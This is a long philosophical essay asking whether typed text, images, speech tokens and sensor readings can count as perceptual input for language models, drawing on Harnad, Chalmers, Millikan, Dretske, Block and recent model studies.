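*Text as a source of perceptual signal* (Yetman, 2025) responds to the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. The learner could follow definitions from word to word without ever reaching the things the words stand for. Harnad thought symbols needed a connection to the senses to escape this circle. Critics of language models have since argued that a system with only text can't represent the world because it can't perceive it.

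Yetman starts from the earliest stage of perception, at which an animal is receptive to something in its surroundings, such as light, pressure waves or airborne chemicals. Each of these is a source of perceptual signal, which means that a suitably receptive agent can perceive the world through it, given further processing. Yetman then argues for two premises:

1. Text written by people carries enough information about the world to be a source of perceptual signal for a suitably receptive agent.
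2. Recent large language models are suitably receptive agents.

Yetman concludes only that a model could solve Harnad's problem without pictures or sound, not that language models perceive. Receptivity isn't enough for perception, since a plant that turns towards a window is receptive to light but doesn't see the window.

An example from the philosopher David Chalmers helps with the first premise. In *Can Large Language Models Think?* (2023), he imagines a huge collection of questions and answers about how to travel between New York subway stations. A model learning to predict the answers would naturally form hypotheses about which stations exist and how the lines connect them. But this example is about the text a model learns from, whereas perception is about what reaches it now. For example, studying the subway map for years can teach someone the network well, but it doesn't let them see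 whether a train is coming.

The relevant text is therefore the text in the context, such as "There's a red mug on the desk," which carries information about the desk if the user is honest and has looked. The first premise is true if "enough information" means enough to distinguish some possible desks from others, but very few sentences would qualify if it means as much as light carries.

The second premise is also easy to accept if receptivity means only that changes in the signal change something inside the system. Replacing "red" with "blue" changes the embeddings and probably the model's answer. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) goes further, reporting that asking a text-only model to "see" moves its internal representations closer to those of an image encoder. But most of the disagreement is about the further processing, especially whether it lets a model perceive the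 mug and not just the sentence.

### A sense for text

Chalmers considers an argument that language models can't think because thought requires senses and they have none. To test the first premise, he describes a "pure thinker", a mind that has never had senses. The idea goes back to the philosopher Avicenna, who in about 1027 imagined a man created fully formed and floating in the air, unable to see anything or to feel the air or his own limbs. Avicenna thought the man would affirm his own existence without affirming that he had a body. This man has senses, although he isn't using them, so Chalmers asks us to imagine an AI system with none at all.

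Chalmers finds no contradiction in the idea of a pure thinker, which has no perceptual input but can do mathematics or think about itself. It could have concepts of time and cause, and suppose that something outside it causes its thoughts. But it would lack the concepts of red and loud, and it couldn't pick out a particular mug as "that one". It would conceive of the outside world largely in terms of structure, much as a person with red-green colour blindness can know how redness relates to other colours. If pure thinkers are possible, reasoning doesn't require perceptual input, so a text-only model's success at reasoning is not evidence that text is perceptual.

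However, Chalmers doesn't classify language models as pure thinkers. He calls their text input and output "arguably a sort of sensory grounding" and suggests that they may have a textual sense with corresponding sensory concepts. The most obvious object of such a sense is text itself, so it might give a model a concept of the word "red", much as vision gives people a concept of the color. Chalmers adds that models can know what explains their text inputs and might also gain knowledge from testimony.

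On this view, a model would sense the words and infer a world that explains them. Chalmers points out that people are in a similar position, because experience doesn't logically guarantee an external world, but an external world explains experience. The comparison makes reading look more like perceiving. But someone can explain a signal without perceiving its cause, as a detective does when working out from footprints that an unseen suspect limps.

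Chalmers says, this time without "arguably", that vision-language-action models, which take in images and control robots, have sensory grounding. So even someone who grants models a textual sense can think that a camera adds something important. His list of what a pure thinker lacks suggests that a camera might add a sensory concept of red and a way to think of a particular mug without first having a description of it. He also says that adapting a text model to recognition and action takes surprisingly little extra training, which fits the single day that LLaVA-1.5 needed.

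### Hearing the rain in English

Ruth Millikan makes a bolder claim than Yetman or Chalmers, but her claim is about people. In *Direct Perception Through Language*, a chapter of her book *Varieties of Meaning* (2004), she argues that understanding language is another form of sensory perception of the world. Her best-known example, which *Is verbal understanding an extended form of perception?* quotes, is the sound of rain. Rain sounds different on a roof, on snow and on water, but we can hear it as rain each time. According to Millikan, it has another sound when somebody says "It's raining!", and another when they say so in French.

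Millikan's argument relies on natural signs, which indicate other things whether or not anyone intends them to. She holds that perception translates natural signs into representations in the perceiver. Signs also form chains, so if A is a sign of B and B is a sign of C, then A is a sign of C. Rain leads a speaker to believe it is raining, and the belief leads the speaker to say so, which makes the words a sign of rain. Millikan thinks a fluent hearer translates the words straight into a representation of rain, without first noticing the words and then inferring something from them. In ordinary conversation, she writes, "it is not language that is most directly perceived by the hearer".

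If this holds for models as well, a model could perceive the same desk through either a typed description or a camera frame. But *Why Verbal Understanding is Unlikely to be an Extended Form of Perception*, a reply to Millikan, notes that she thinks only humans can perceive flexibly through "detached" signs, such as a sentence about rain in another city. Extending the account to models would therefore require showing that a language model has this capacity too.

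Even for people, it is disputed whether understanding speech is perceptual. Fluent listeners understand a sentence quickly and can't easily avoid understanding it, just as they can't help seeing a cup in front of them. Nes, in *On What We Experience When We Hear People Speak*, defends the view that fluent comprehension is like seeing something as a cup or seeing that a person is sad. Gross (2022), in *Is there an empirical case for semantic perception?*, argues that results in perception science don't support treating ordinary comprehension as a perceptual process.

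Even if Nes is right, Millikan's claim doesn't follow. In an example from *Seeing and Hearing Meanings*, a guest asks whether there is anything to drink, and the host hears a question about beer. If grasping meaning is a kind of perception, the host has misperceived what the guest said. If the guest instead says "It's raining" on a dry day and the host understands the sentence, the host has correctly perceived what was said but, on Millikan's view, has presumably misperceived the weather. A defender of Millikan has to show that people perceive both what a sentence means and what it is about.

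Osorio-Kupferblum (2013), in *Hearing it rain*, finds Millikan's account of how people acquire language compelling because it builds on their ability to keep track of objects, but argues that equating understanding with sense perception undermines the account. Weimer (2023), in *Language as a Perceptual System*, questions the opposite assumption, that communicating and perceiving must be different kinds of function. That challenge is fair, but a single system could serve both functions even if some of its messages are not perceptions of what they describe.

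### Why a description looks like testimony

On the more familiar view, a typed description is testimony. A user who describes a desk, for example, has looked at it, formed an opinion about what is on it, and told the model. We wouldn't call someone an eyewitness to a car crash if they had only heard about it from a witness, even if they believed every word.

One reason is that the witness's judgement affects everything they report, which is what Walton's test detects. Millikan's supporters can reply, as Walton's other critics do, that a reliable chain needn't stop being perceptual when it passes through a mind.

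People can also lie, but that doesn't show that honest reports can't be perceptual, just as the possibility of stage scenery doesn't show that nobody sees real houses. Lying does make text easier to fake than camera input, since a user only has to type a different sentence, while deceiving a model through its camera requires interfering with the scene or the equipment. If the user would have typed "red" whatever colour the mug was, then even a true report of a red mug fails Lewis's conditions. But an honest user's report does depend on the mug.

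A better objection is that people can understand a sentence without accepting it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after the viewer has measured them. By contrast, a reader who knows there is no tiger in the kitchen can understand "There's a tiger in the kitchen" without it seeming to them that one is there. This contrast is hard to apply to a model without assuming that things seem some way to it. One could ask instead whether a model can disregard an input when told that it is unreliable. But pictures may be no harder for a model to disregard than sentences, so the contrast may not separate the two in models as it does in people.

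It is also unclear whether the model would perceive the words or the world they describe. Suppose the mug is blue, but the user types "red" and the model repeats the error. We would say that the user misinformed the model, which understood the sentence correctly. By contrast, someone who mistakes a white mug for a pink one while wearing tinted glasses has misperceived the mug, even though the glasses are at fault. This suggests that we ordinarily think a reader perceives at most the words.

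But pictures can be treated the same way. If the user edits a photograph so that a blue mug appears red, a model that reports a red mug has described the picture correctly. Walton can say that when a photograph is unedited, we see the mug itself through it. Anyone who rejects this view of photographs seems committed to saying that the model takes in both pictures and sentences but doesn't perceive the mug through either.

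*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) makes a different case against text, comparing language to a codebook in which text supplies only the entry numbers and the reader's senses must supply the contents. A model without sensors must infer those contents from how the entries relate to one another. So the word "red" can direct a sighted reader to something they have seen, which it cannot do for a text-only model.

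This objection is much weaker against a vision-language model, which has learned from pictures as well as text. When a user types "red mug", such a model may be able to draw on visual information from its training. But that would be more like imagining a red mug than perceiving the one on the desk. Similarly, a sighted person who hears the same words over the telephone knows what red looks like but can't see the mug.

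### Whether learned decoding rules out perception

Text informs only people who have learned the language. A reader who knows no French learns nothing about a mug from "une tasse rouge", but nobody has to learn a convention to see a mug. If perception can't depend on learned decoding, text can't be perceptual.

Sensory-substitution devices are a good test of this requirement. They convert a camera's picture into signals that blind people can use, such as vibrations on the skin or sounds. Beginners notice little except the vibrations or sounds, but with training they can learn to locate and recognise some objects. Ophelia Deroy and Malika Auvray proposed in 2012 that using such a device is closer to reading than to seeing, because it is a learned skill built on a sense the person already has.

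People may learn to use these devices in the way they learn to read and still perceive the objects in front of the camera, even though readers don't perceive what they read about. Imagine a woman who uses a device to reach for a cup. If somebody moves the cup, the pattern on her skin changes whatever anyone believes about where it is, and she can correct her reach. It would be odd to say that she has only read about the cup, but if a friend had told her where it was, it would be natural to say that she had only heard about it. She had to learn to interpret both the device and the friend's language, so learned decoding can't explain why the two cases seem different.

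If text doesn't count as perceptual input because a model must learn to decode it, then LLaVA-1.5's image tokens don't count either, since they depend on a trained projector. One could answer that the projector preserves many similarities between pictures, whereas the link between the word "mug" and mugs is arbitrary. That difference in format may be important, but a system might have to learn to decode either format.

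So the thermometer reading, which is nobody's testimony, is more plausibly perceptual than the typed description. The fuel-gauge objection still applies to it, but having to learn what "21.5 °C" means is not a good enough reason to exclude it. However, Yetman's first premise is about text written by people, which is harder to defend as perceptual than text from a sensor.

### Referring to things without perceiving them

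The symbol grounding problem is mainly about reference, which is the relation between a representation and what it stands for. Most people have never seen enriched uranium, but they can think about it. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) use this example to argue that a language model's internal states can refer to things in the world even if the model has learned only from text.

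Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish this referential grounding from sensorimotor grounding, which connects the representation of a word such as "dog" with sensory representations, such as an image of a dog. Harnad proposed sensorimotor grounding as a solution to the problem he had raised. They object that it connects one representation inside the system to another and leaves open how either connects to dogs.

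Coelho Mollo and Millière propose two conditions for an internal state to refer to something. First, the state must carry information about the thing, possibly through a long causal chain. A text-only model can meet this condition through the people who wrote its training text, just as most of us depend on other people for our knowledge of uranium. Second, evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carries that information, which gives it the function of doing so. Without this function, there would be no standard by which the state could be wrong. They argue that when developers train a chatbot to prefer factually accurate answers, the training selects internal states for keeping track of the facts.

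They suggest more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. The model formed an internal record of which squares were empty and which held the current player's or the opponent's pieces. When researchers altered that record so that a piece changed sides, the model's predictions changed to match. This is strong evidence that text can give a model an internal state that tracks something beyond the text. But a list of Othello moves determines the whole position, whereas ordinary descriptions leave out nearly everything about a scene.

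Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that multimodality is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Text-only models can have reference, and CLIP may lack it despite its images, because its training rewarded it only for matching them with captions. They also say that connecting an image encoder to a frozen language model adds nothing to whatever reference the language model already had. They give Flamingo and LLaVA as examples, but LLaVA-1.5's backbone was frozen only in the first training stage. By their own standard, later training on correct answers about photographs could give the backbone new states with the function of tracking what the photographs show.

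None of this means that a text-only model perceives anything. Reference can occur without perception, as uranium shows, and one of Coelho Mollo and Millière's thought experiments suggests that perception can also occur without reference. They imagine an untrained model that has, by coincidence, exactly the same parameters as a trained one. They deny that its internal states refer to anything, because it has no history of learning. But if it were a vision-language model connected to a camera, its embeddings and answers would depend on the desk just as the trained model's do. It would therefore satisfy, from the first frame, Lewis's conditions as extended to models, even though, on their theory, nothing inside it would yet refer to a mug.

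Critics dispute even the claim about reference. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but maintains that the problem is unsolved. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that human authors have already connected words to the world through perception and action, and that language models can add nothing to that connection. Coelho Mollo and Millière would answer that a model's dependence on people explains how its states came to have meaning, and doesn't show that they have none. In their 2026 blog post about the paper, they accept that complete dependence on human mediation differs substantially from the biological case.

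This difference matters more for perception than for reference. Someone can refer to a mug by relying entirely on a friend who has seen it, but on the ordinary view only the friend has perceived it. Yetman's conclusion that symbol grounding doesn't require pictures could therefore be true even if text is not a perceptual signal. On Millikan's view, reading the typed description would count as perception, but only if the reader has the capacity she reserves for humans and a chain of signs can still count as perception after passing through another person's judgement.

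Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people also stand between a model and the world in most photographs, since somebody chooses what to photograph. They allow that images may still give more direct access than language to some properties, such as shape, because pictures are iconic throughout and language is iconic only in places. This reason doesn't depend on who made the image.

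## Sensory richness as the mark of perception

A photograph of a desk seems to contain more than any sentence about it. "There's a red mug on the desk" leaves out the shape of the handle, the scratches on the wood and the shadow under the mug, and a longer description would still leave out a lot. This is probably the most natural reason to think that a picture lets a model perceive something, while a description only gives the model information about it.

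But "richness" can mean that a picture contains more information than text, or that it holds information in a different format. An encyclopedia, for example, contains more information than a passport photograph, but only the photograph is a picture.

### How much each kind of token can hold

One bit of information distinguishes two equally likely possibilities, two bits distinguish four, and n bits distinguish 2ⁿ. So a token chosen from a list of K entries can hold at most log₂ K bits.

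A Chameleon picture consists of 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 entries. Since 8,192 is 2¹³, each token holds at most 13 bits, and the whole picture holds at most 1,024 × 13 = 13,312 bits, or less than two kilobytes. The picture's pixels take up about 6.3 million bits.

Each of Moshi's sound tokens comes from a codebook of 2,048 entries, so it can carry at most 11 bits. At 12.5 frames per second and eight tokens per frame, the limit is 12.5 × 8 × 11 = 1,100 bits per second, which matches the rate that Défossez and colleagues give. A transcript of English speech needs only three or four text tokens per second. Moshi's text vocabulary allows 15 bits per token, so the transcript's limit is 45 to 60 bits per second. The larger text vocabulary in *DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) has about 129,000 entries and allows 17 bits per token, which gives a similar limit of about 56 bits per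 second at 3.3 tokens per second. The sound codes therefore have room for about twenty times as much information as the transcript.

Some of that capacity encodes information that a transcript omits. Défossez and colleagues mention emotion, accent and background noise. *Probing the phon\* representations of the Mimi codebooks* (2026) cites Ballier and colleagues, who argued that the last seven codebooks partly encode features such as pitch. *Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?* (2026) adds that the division between "semantic" and "acoustic" codebooks may be less clear-cut than Mimi's designers first proposed.

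These figures are upper limits, which a token would reach only if every entry were equally likely. After "There's a mug on the", a reader can nearly guess "desk", so the word provides far fewer than 17 bits. A patch of sky next to another is also easy to guess.

Continuous embeddings aren't limited to the entries in a codebook. LLaVA-1.5's backbone receives 576 embeddings of 5,120 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, they take up about 47 million bits. But the resized photograph has only 336 × 336 pixels with three 8-bit colour values each, or about 2.7 million bits. The extra 44 million bits add no information about the photograph, because the same pixels always produce the same embeddings.

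Information theory states this as the data-processing inequality. Let S be the scene, P the pixels and E the embeddings, which the encoder computes only from P. Then

I(S; E) ≤ I(S; P),

where I(S; E) is the amount by which learning E reduces uncertainty about S. An encoder can lose information about the scene, but it can never add any.

A trained encoder brings a great deal of general knowledge to a photograph, but its information about the particular scene comes only from the pixels. It may have learned that mugs usually have handles, for example, but it would have learned this whether or not the mug in the photograph has one. If the handle would be out of sight, the encoder can only guess whether it is there. Training can make the information in the pixels easier to use, just as a radiologist's training helps her get more out of an X-ray than the patient can from the same image.

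The amount of information doesn't separate pictures from text. At 17 bits per token, a document of about 780 tokens, or roughly 600 words, has the same upper limit on information as a Chameleon picture. A 100,000-word novel supplies up to 2.3 million bits, which is close to the limit for a LLaVA-1.5 photograph, but nobody would say that this makes the novel more perceptual than the Chameleon picture.

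### A child's eyes and a library of text

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known argument from quantity in 2024. He estimated that developers train a large language model on about 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two million fibres of the optic nerves each deliver 10 bytes per second, the child has received about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, or 50 times as much as the model.

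The estimate for the optic nerves may be too high. In 2006, Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated from recordings of guinea pig retinas that a human retina sends about 10 million bits per second, roughly an eighth of LeCun's figure. LeCun later assumed one byte per fibre per second and a larger text corpus, which makes the totals for vision and text roughly equal.

A second reply is that most of what reaches the eyes is redundant, since a room looks nearly the same from one moment to the next. LeCun answers that a learner needs redundancy, because it can only discover regularities in data that has some redundancy. This seems right, but redundancy also makes the raw number of bytes a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2025) make a related point in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimating that people's behaviour, even in tasks such as fast typing,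 reflects only about 10 bits per second, although the senses gather vastly more.

Blind people also learn a great deal about the visible world. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people blind from birth had learned about the shapes, textures and sizes of things partly through language, though they had much more trouble than sighted people grouping animals by colour. Blind people can touch and hear, so they aren't comparable to a text-only model, but their case suggests that a lack of visual data mainly affects knowledge of a few properties.

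Yang and colleagues examined whether training on pictures gives language models more knowledge of this kind. They tested 30 models on over 1,700 items about sensory knowledge. In one task, a model passed if its embeddings placed a sensory word closer to a synonym than to an antonym, for example "small" closer to "little" than to "big". The other task had 1,400 multiple-choice questions, such as which fruit has the roughest skin, how the hue of burgundy differs from red, and which way the opening of a 7 faces after a rotation.

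On the multiple-choice questions, four vision-language models scored an average of only 2.32 percentage points higher than the text-only models they were built from, with gains between 1.6 and 3.4 points. The best model overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%, and people scored 86%. Models did worst on the visual questions, where the highest score (61%) came from Qwen-Max, a text-only model. In the word task, the text-only model BERT did best overall with 72%, but CLIP, which had learned from images, did best on the visual words with 75%.

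These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the pairs differ in more than vision. For instance, the team compared the smaller Qwen2 vision model with a text model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Compared with the version that had, it would have gained 3.2 points instead of 1.6. The results still make it hard to argue that adding pictures automatically gives a model much more sensory knowledge. When Yang and colleagues trained GPT-4o-Mini on their own questions, its score rose from 58% to 79%. The training closely matched the test, so the comparison isn't fair, but it shows that training on text can greatly improve a model's score on such questions.

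None of the questions included a picture, so the study measured what the models had learned from earlier pictures, not what they take in when a user uploads a new one. LeCun's comparison has the same limit because it concerns years of learning. Someone who has just gained their sight has almost no visual history, but they may still see the mug in front of them.

### Analog and digital formats

The format of information might distinguish perception even if its quantity doesn't. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske contrasts a picture of a cup of coffee with the statement that the cup has coffee in it. The statement conveys nothing more specific about the cup, but the picture can't show that the cup has coffee in it without also showing roughly how full it is, how dark the coffee is and what shape the cup has.

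According to Dretske, a signal carries a fact about something in digital form if it carries no more specific information about that thing, and in analog form if it does. He thinks that sensory experience is analog and that we convert it to digital form when we recognise something or form a belief about it. To come to believe that the cup has coffee in it, a person has to pick out this fact and ignore most of what they see.

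This explains much of the intuition that a typed description comes too late to be perceptual. The user's eyes took in the desk in analog form, and the user discarded nearly all the detail before typing a word. A model that receives a photograph still has to pick out what matters from the detail itself.

Tokens from a finite codebook can still carry information in analog form, in Dretske's sense. If Chameleon receives a picture of the cup, the 1,024 discrete tokens that encode the picture can show how much coffee is in the cup. But text also carries some facts in analog form. "There's a red mug on the desk" carries the fact that there is a mug in analog form, because it also gives the colour, and "21.5 °C" does the same for the fact that the room is above 20 degrees. Pictures usually carry far more extra detail than sentences, but Dretske's definition doesn't provide a sharp boundary between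 the two.

Nelson Goodman's *Languages of Art* (1968) uses a stricter standard, density. A system of symbols is dense if there is always a third symbol between any two, as with the possible heights of mercury in an unmarked thermometer. A codebook isn't dense, since there is no entry between two neighbouring ones. Neither is a digital photograph, because each colour value has only 256 levels, and even LLaVA-1.5's "continuous" embeddings consist of numbers with limited precision. If perception required density, digitising the image in the camera would rule it out, whatever encoder the model used. Lewis's prosthetic eye, which contains a computer, would probably fail as well.

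Goodman's idea of repleteness is more useful here. He compares a drawing of Mount Fuji by Hokusai with an electrocardiogram, and supposes that their lines have the same shape. Only the height of the line at each point matters in the electrocardiogram, but the drawing is more replete because the line's thickness, colour and contrast with the paper matter too. When a user types a word, the model never receives the font, whereas a photograph of a handwritten word also gives it the slant of the letters and any coffee stain next to them.

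In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), Ned Block argues that perception is by its nature iconic, nonconceptual and nonpropositional. By "nonpropositional", he means that perception doesn't have the form of a claim, such as "the mug is red", although it can be more or less accurate. By "nonconceptual", he means that it doesn't use concepts, the components from which we build such claims in thought. One of his main examples is babies a few months old, who respond differently to different colour categories but apparently can't yet use colour to reason about objects.

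A sentence in a model's context is propositional and conceptual if anything is. It is harder to say whether image tokens are nonconceptual. Training CLIP to match pictures with captions favored preserving whatever people tend to put into words, so its output might be more conceptual than a picture is. Even if image tokens had all three of Block's properties, they might not be perceptual, since he allows that mental imagery can be iconic too.

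### Whether parts of the input stand for parts of the scene

A simple test for iconic format is Jerry Fodor's picture principle, under which each part of a picture depicts part of what the whole picture depicts. If someone cuts a photograph of a desk in two, each half shows part of the desk. If they cut up the sentence "There's a red mug on the desk", they may get "mug on the", which doesn't describe any part of the desk. Unlike a sentence, which divides into words and phrases, a picture has no particular places where it has to be cut.

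The patches that go into LLaVA-1.5's encoder pass this test. The embeddings that come out may pass only roughly, because the encoder mixes information from all the patches into each embedding. This mixing alone doesn't disqualify the model, since cells in the human visual system also respond to a spot differently depending on what surrounds it.

The successor to DeepSeek-OCR is a more difficult case. *DeepSeek-OCR 2* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2026) adds a set of learned queries to the encoder, equal in number to its visual tokens. Each query can draw on the whole image and on the queries before it, and only the results of the queries go to the language model. No query represents a fixed square of the page. Wei and colleagues compare this with human vision, in which the eyes move according to what they find instead of scanning from the top left to the bottom right. On a document-reading benchmark,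 the new model scored 91.09, compared with 87.36 for its predecessor. If perception required each token to stand for one part of the scene, this change might have made the model less perceptual while making it better at reading pages.

Block's broader idea of iconic format avoids this result. He focuses on whether relations between representations mirror relations between the things they represent, as when similar shades produce similar representations. A system could meet this condition without a separate token for each patch.

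Discrete tokens do better on Fodor's test than on Block's. Chameleon's 1,024 tokens form a grid, and each mainly represents its own square of the picture. But the codebook's entries are numbered arbitrarily, so entry 4,000 needn't look anything like entry 4,001. According to *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* (2024), the tokenizer represents each entry as a list of 256 numbers, which can be more or less similar to another entry's list. The backbone receives only the entry's number and has to learn which entries are similar, much as it does for words. A small change in brightness may also leave a token unchanged or replace it with a different one. A finite codebook therefore makes gradual change coarser, but parts of the input can still stand for parts of the scene.

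Mimi's tokens pass Fodor's test only in time. The first half of the sequence stands for the first half of the sound, although each frame's tokens can also depend on several seconds of earlier sound. Within a frame, the last of the eight tokens only refines earlier ones. It doesn't stand for a part of the voice, just as the final digit of "1.837 metres" doesn't stand for a part of the person being measured.

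### The same page as text and as a picture

A picture of a page of text gives a model the content of text in the format of an image. In principle, users could supply everything this way. *See the Text* (2025) describes a system that renders text as images, with letters seven pixels high, and sends them through the vision encoder instead of splitting the text into word tokens. One of its examples is the question "What does DNA stand for?" If image tokens were perceptual merely because of how they enter the model, rendering any question as an image would make it perceptual.

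DeepSeek-OCR tests how few image tokens are enough to transcribe a page. The encoder turns a page of 512 by 512 pixels into 64 tokens, or one of 640 by 640 pixels into 100, and a language model transcribes the text from these tokens. Wei and colleagues tested it on 100 English pages, each containing 600 to 1,300 text tokens. Transcription precision was about 97% with up to about ten text tokens per image token. It fell to about 60% for the longest pages, which had nearly twenty text tokens per image token. Wei and colleagues suggest that complex layouts and blurred letters may explain the decline.

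This compression is possible because ten text tokens contain at most 170 bits, and an image embedding has room for far more than that. But Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, suspected that the language model was guessing many of the words, so they tested it on pages of random letters, which it couldn't guess from knowledge of English. With 64, 100 and 256 image tokens per page, precision fell to 19.8%, 42.1% and 61.7%, compared with 88%, 95% and 98% on ordinary text. In another test, they misspelled "already" as "ayreadl", and the model wrote "already".

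Liang and colleagues conclude that most of the accuracy in the compressed modes comes from language rather than vision. That may be too strong, because random letters also contain more information than English does. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English contains about one bit per letter for a reader who uses the context, whereas a random choice from 52 upper- and lower-case letters contains 5.7 bits. A page of random letters may therefore need several times as much room. On the other hand, PaddleOCR-v5, a conventional character-recognition program with no language model to predict the English, reached 89.5% on the random pages, so much of the text was legible, at least to a different system. Human readers overlook misspellings too, and we don't conclude that they can't see the page. But we can't determine from DeepSeek-OCR's compression figures how much of a page it took from the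 pixels.

Pictures of text can also be misread because of where the letters fall on the patch grid, which can't happen with typed text. *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* (2026) describes three stages as a page becomes denser. Recognition is stable at first, then becomes unstable because the letters don't line up well with the patches, and finally collapses because the tokens have run out of capacity. The errors in the middle stage are reversible, so the information hasn't been lost.

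The difference in format also affects what models do with text they can read. Ge (2026), in *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?*, gave five models long articles either as text or as images and asked multiple-choice questions about them. Two of the models, Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi-K3, could transcribe 98.7% and 99.8% of the words from the images, yet all five did worse with images and produced longer outputs. Kimi-K3 scored 95% with text and 92% with images, and its outputs were about twice as long with images. When Ge gave the model its own transcription as text, its accuracy and the length of its reasoning returned to normal. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) reports larger average gaps across 18 models, of 15.2 points on questions with no other picture and 10.5 points on questions with one.

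*Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) found a similar loss of accuracy, but its models wrote much shorter outputs and skipped calculation steps when the text arrived as an image. Ge suggests that this may depend on whether a model reasons explicitly before it answers. In either case, the models behaved differently when the same words came in a different format. That is a reason to take format seriously, but nothing here suggests that the models perceived an article's subject any better when they received the article as an image.

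*TokenSwap* (2026) separates the two changes involved in replacing a word with a photograph by comparing a phrase as text, the same phrase drawn as an image, and a natural picture of what the phrase refers to. For seven of the nine models it covers, reading the phrase from an image lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 7 percentage points. Between 72% and 95% of the total loss came from replacing the drawn phrase with the natural picture. Dretske's distinction may explain this. The word "dog" picks out one fact, but a photograph of a dog also shows a breed, a size and a lawn, and the model has to work out which of these details are relevant to the question. On this interpretation, a drawn word is still a word for most purposes, even though it consists of image tokens.

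### Senses that deliver very little

People can perceive things in very little detail. Someone with severe cataracts may be able to tell only whether a lamp is on, but they still see its light. A person who holds a hand near a stove feels its warmth without learning much else about it. If perception required a lot of information, these people would not be perceiving anything, which seems plainly wrong.

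A defender of richness can answer that what matters is format, not quantity, and that these senses have the right format. Warmth feels stronger as the stove gets hotter, so the feeling mirrors the temperature, as Block's version of iconic format requires. But the feeling doesn't obviously have parts that stand for parts of the heat, as Fodor's picture principle requires. So Fodor's principle would be too strict for perception in general, even if it works well for vision.

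A thermometer with 401 possible readings supplies at most 8.6 bits per reading. As text, the readings don't mirror the temperature well, because going from "19.9" to "20.0" changes every digit, while going from "20.0" to "30.0" changes only one. But engineers could use a small projector to turn each reading into an embedding that changes smoothly with the temperature. The model would then receive the temperature in an iconic format, from the same sensor and with no more information than before.

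Converting digits into a smoothly varying quantity before they reach the model's backbone seems unlikely to turn a mere report into perception. The backbone's first few layers might do the same conversion, and the two inputs would then be represented in much the same way. Someone who thinks format is decisive has to explain where in the system it counts, and why a conversion just before the backbone matters more than the same conversion in its first layers. Most plausibly, format affects how much processing a system needs to use an input and how finely it can respond. These differences affect how good a sense is, but a system with a poor sense can still perceive.

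### Richness in the eight test inputs

The table gives an upper limit on the information in each input. It applies Fodor's principle to the thing in the world that the input is most directly about. For images, the lower figure is for Chameleon's tokens and the higher figure is for LLaVA-1.5's pixels.

| Input | Most information it can hold | Do its parts stand for parts of the thing? |
|---|---|---|
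| Live camera frame | 13,312 bits to 2.7 million bits | Yes, parts of the desk |
| Photograph from 1930 | The same | Yes, parts of the street |
| Generated picture | The same | Yes, but of a street that doesn't exist |
| Page supplied as a picture | The same | Yes for the page, no for what the text describes |
| Live speech | 1,100 bits per second | Yes for stretches of sound, no for what the speaker describes |
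| Live transcript | About 56 bits per second | Only word by word, and not for the voice |
| Thermometer reading | About 9 bits per reading | No |
| Typed description | About 200 bits | No |

A transcript resembles a recording in a limited way, because its first half stands for the first half of what the speaker said. But it has privileged parts, since half of a written word needn't stand for half of the spoken word. It also leaves out pitch, loudness and timing.

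Format separates photographs from typed descriptions better than causal origin does, and it also explains why the thermometer's text seems different from a camera's picture. But the generated picture has the same format and capacity as the camera frame, although nobody could perceive a street through it. A photograph from 1930 can also be as detailed as a frame from a live camera, even if the street burned down decades ago.

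## Present-tense timing as the mark of perception

Perhaps an input is perceptual when it presents its object as here and now. When someone sees a mug, it seems to be in front of them at that moment. Remembering a mug doesn't give this impression, and neither does reading about one, since a sentence can be about last year as easily as about today. A live camera frame shows a desk that is there now, whereas the street in a 1930 photograph may be gone.

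### Presence and delay

*The Feelings of Presence* (Dokic, 2024) explains that philosophers have used this impression, often called the "feeling of presence", to distinguish perception from imagination, dreams and looking at pictures. Mohan Matthen gives the example of looking down at a black keyboard. He could imagine the same keyboard in perfect detail, but it wouldn't seem to be there. Matthen thinks an image can represent two events as simultaneous but can't represent either of them as happening now. In his view, the part of the visual system that guides movement adds the "now", for instance when it lines up our grip with a pencil. Barkasi, in *Does what we dream feel present?*, divides the feeling into immersion and availability for action, partly because he thinks this movement-guiding system shuts off in some dreams. One difficulty for Matthen is that hallucinated objects can also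 seem present, although there is nothing to grip.

Matthen's point about images applies directly to a model, even though we can't assume the model has feelings. In a system like LLaVA-1.5, a camera frame and a copy of it replayed a year later produce the same embeddings. Even a clock in the picture would show the same time in both. To treat one scene as current and the other as old, the model needs information besides the image.

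Human perception isn't strictly about the present either. Robin Le Poidevin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience and Perception of Time*, distinguishes perceiving the present from perceiving something as present. Light, sound and nerve signals take time to travel, so we only perceive the past. The brain may need 100 to 500 milliseconds to form a full visual impression of a nearby object. Light from a star can take centuries to reach us, and the star may no longer exist when we see it.

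It seems better to say that someone who looks at a dead star sees the star as it was. Some philosophers argue instead that we can be directly aware only of what exists now, so the person must be aware of something else. Since all perception involves some delay, they conclude that we never directly perceive any external object, even a mug. Their first premise is doubtful. Le Poidevin points out that people who think we see a distant tree directly aren't troubled by the fact that it affects us only through light that reaches our eyes. If distance in space doesn't prevent direct perception, it is unclear why distance in time should.

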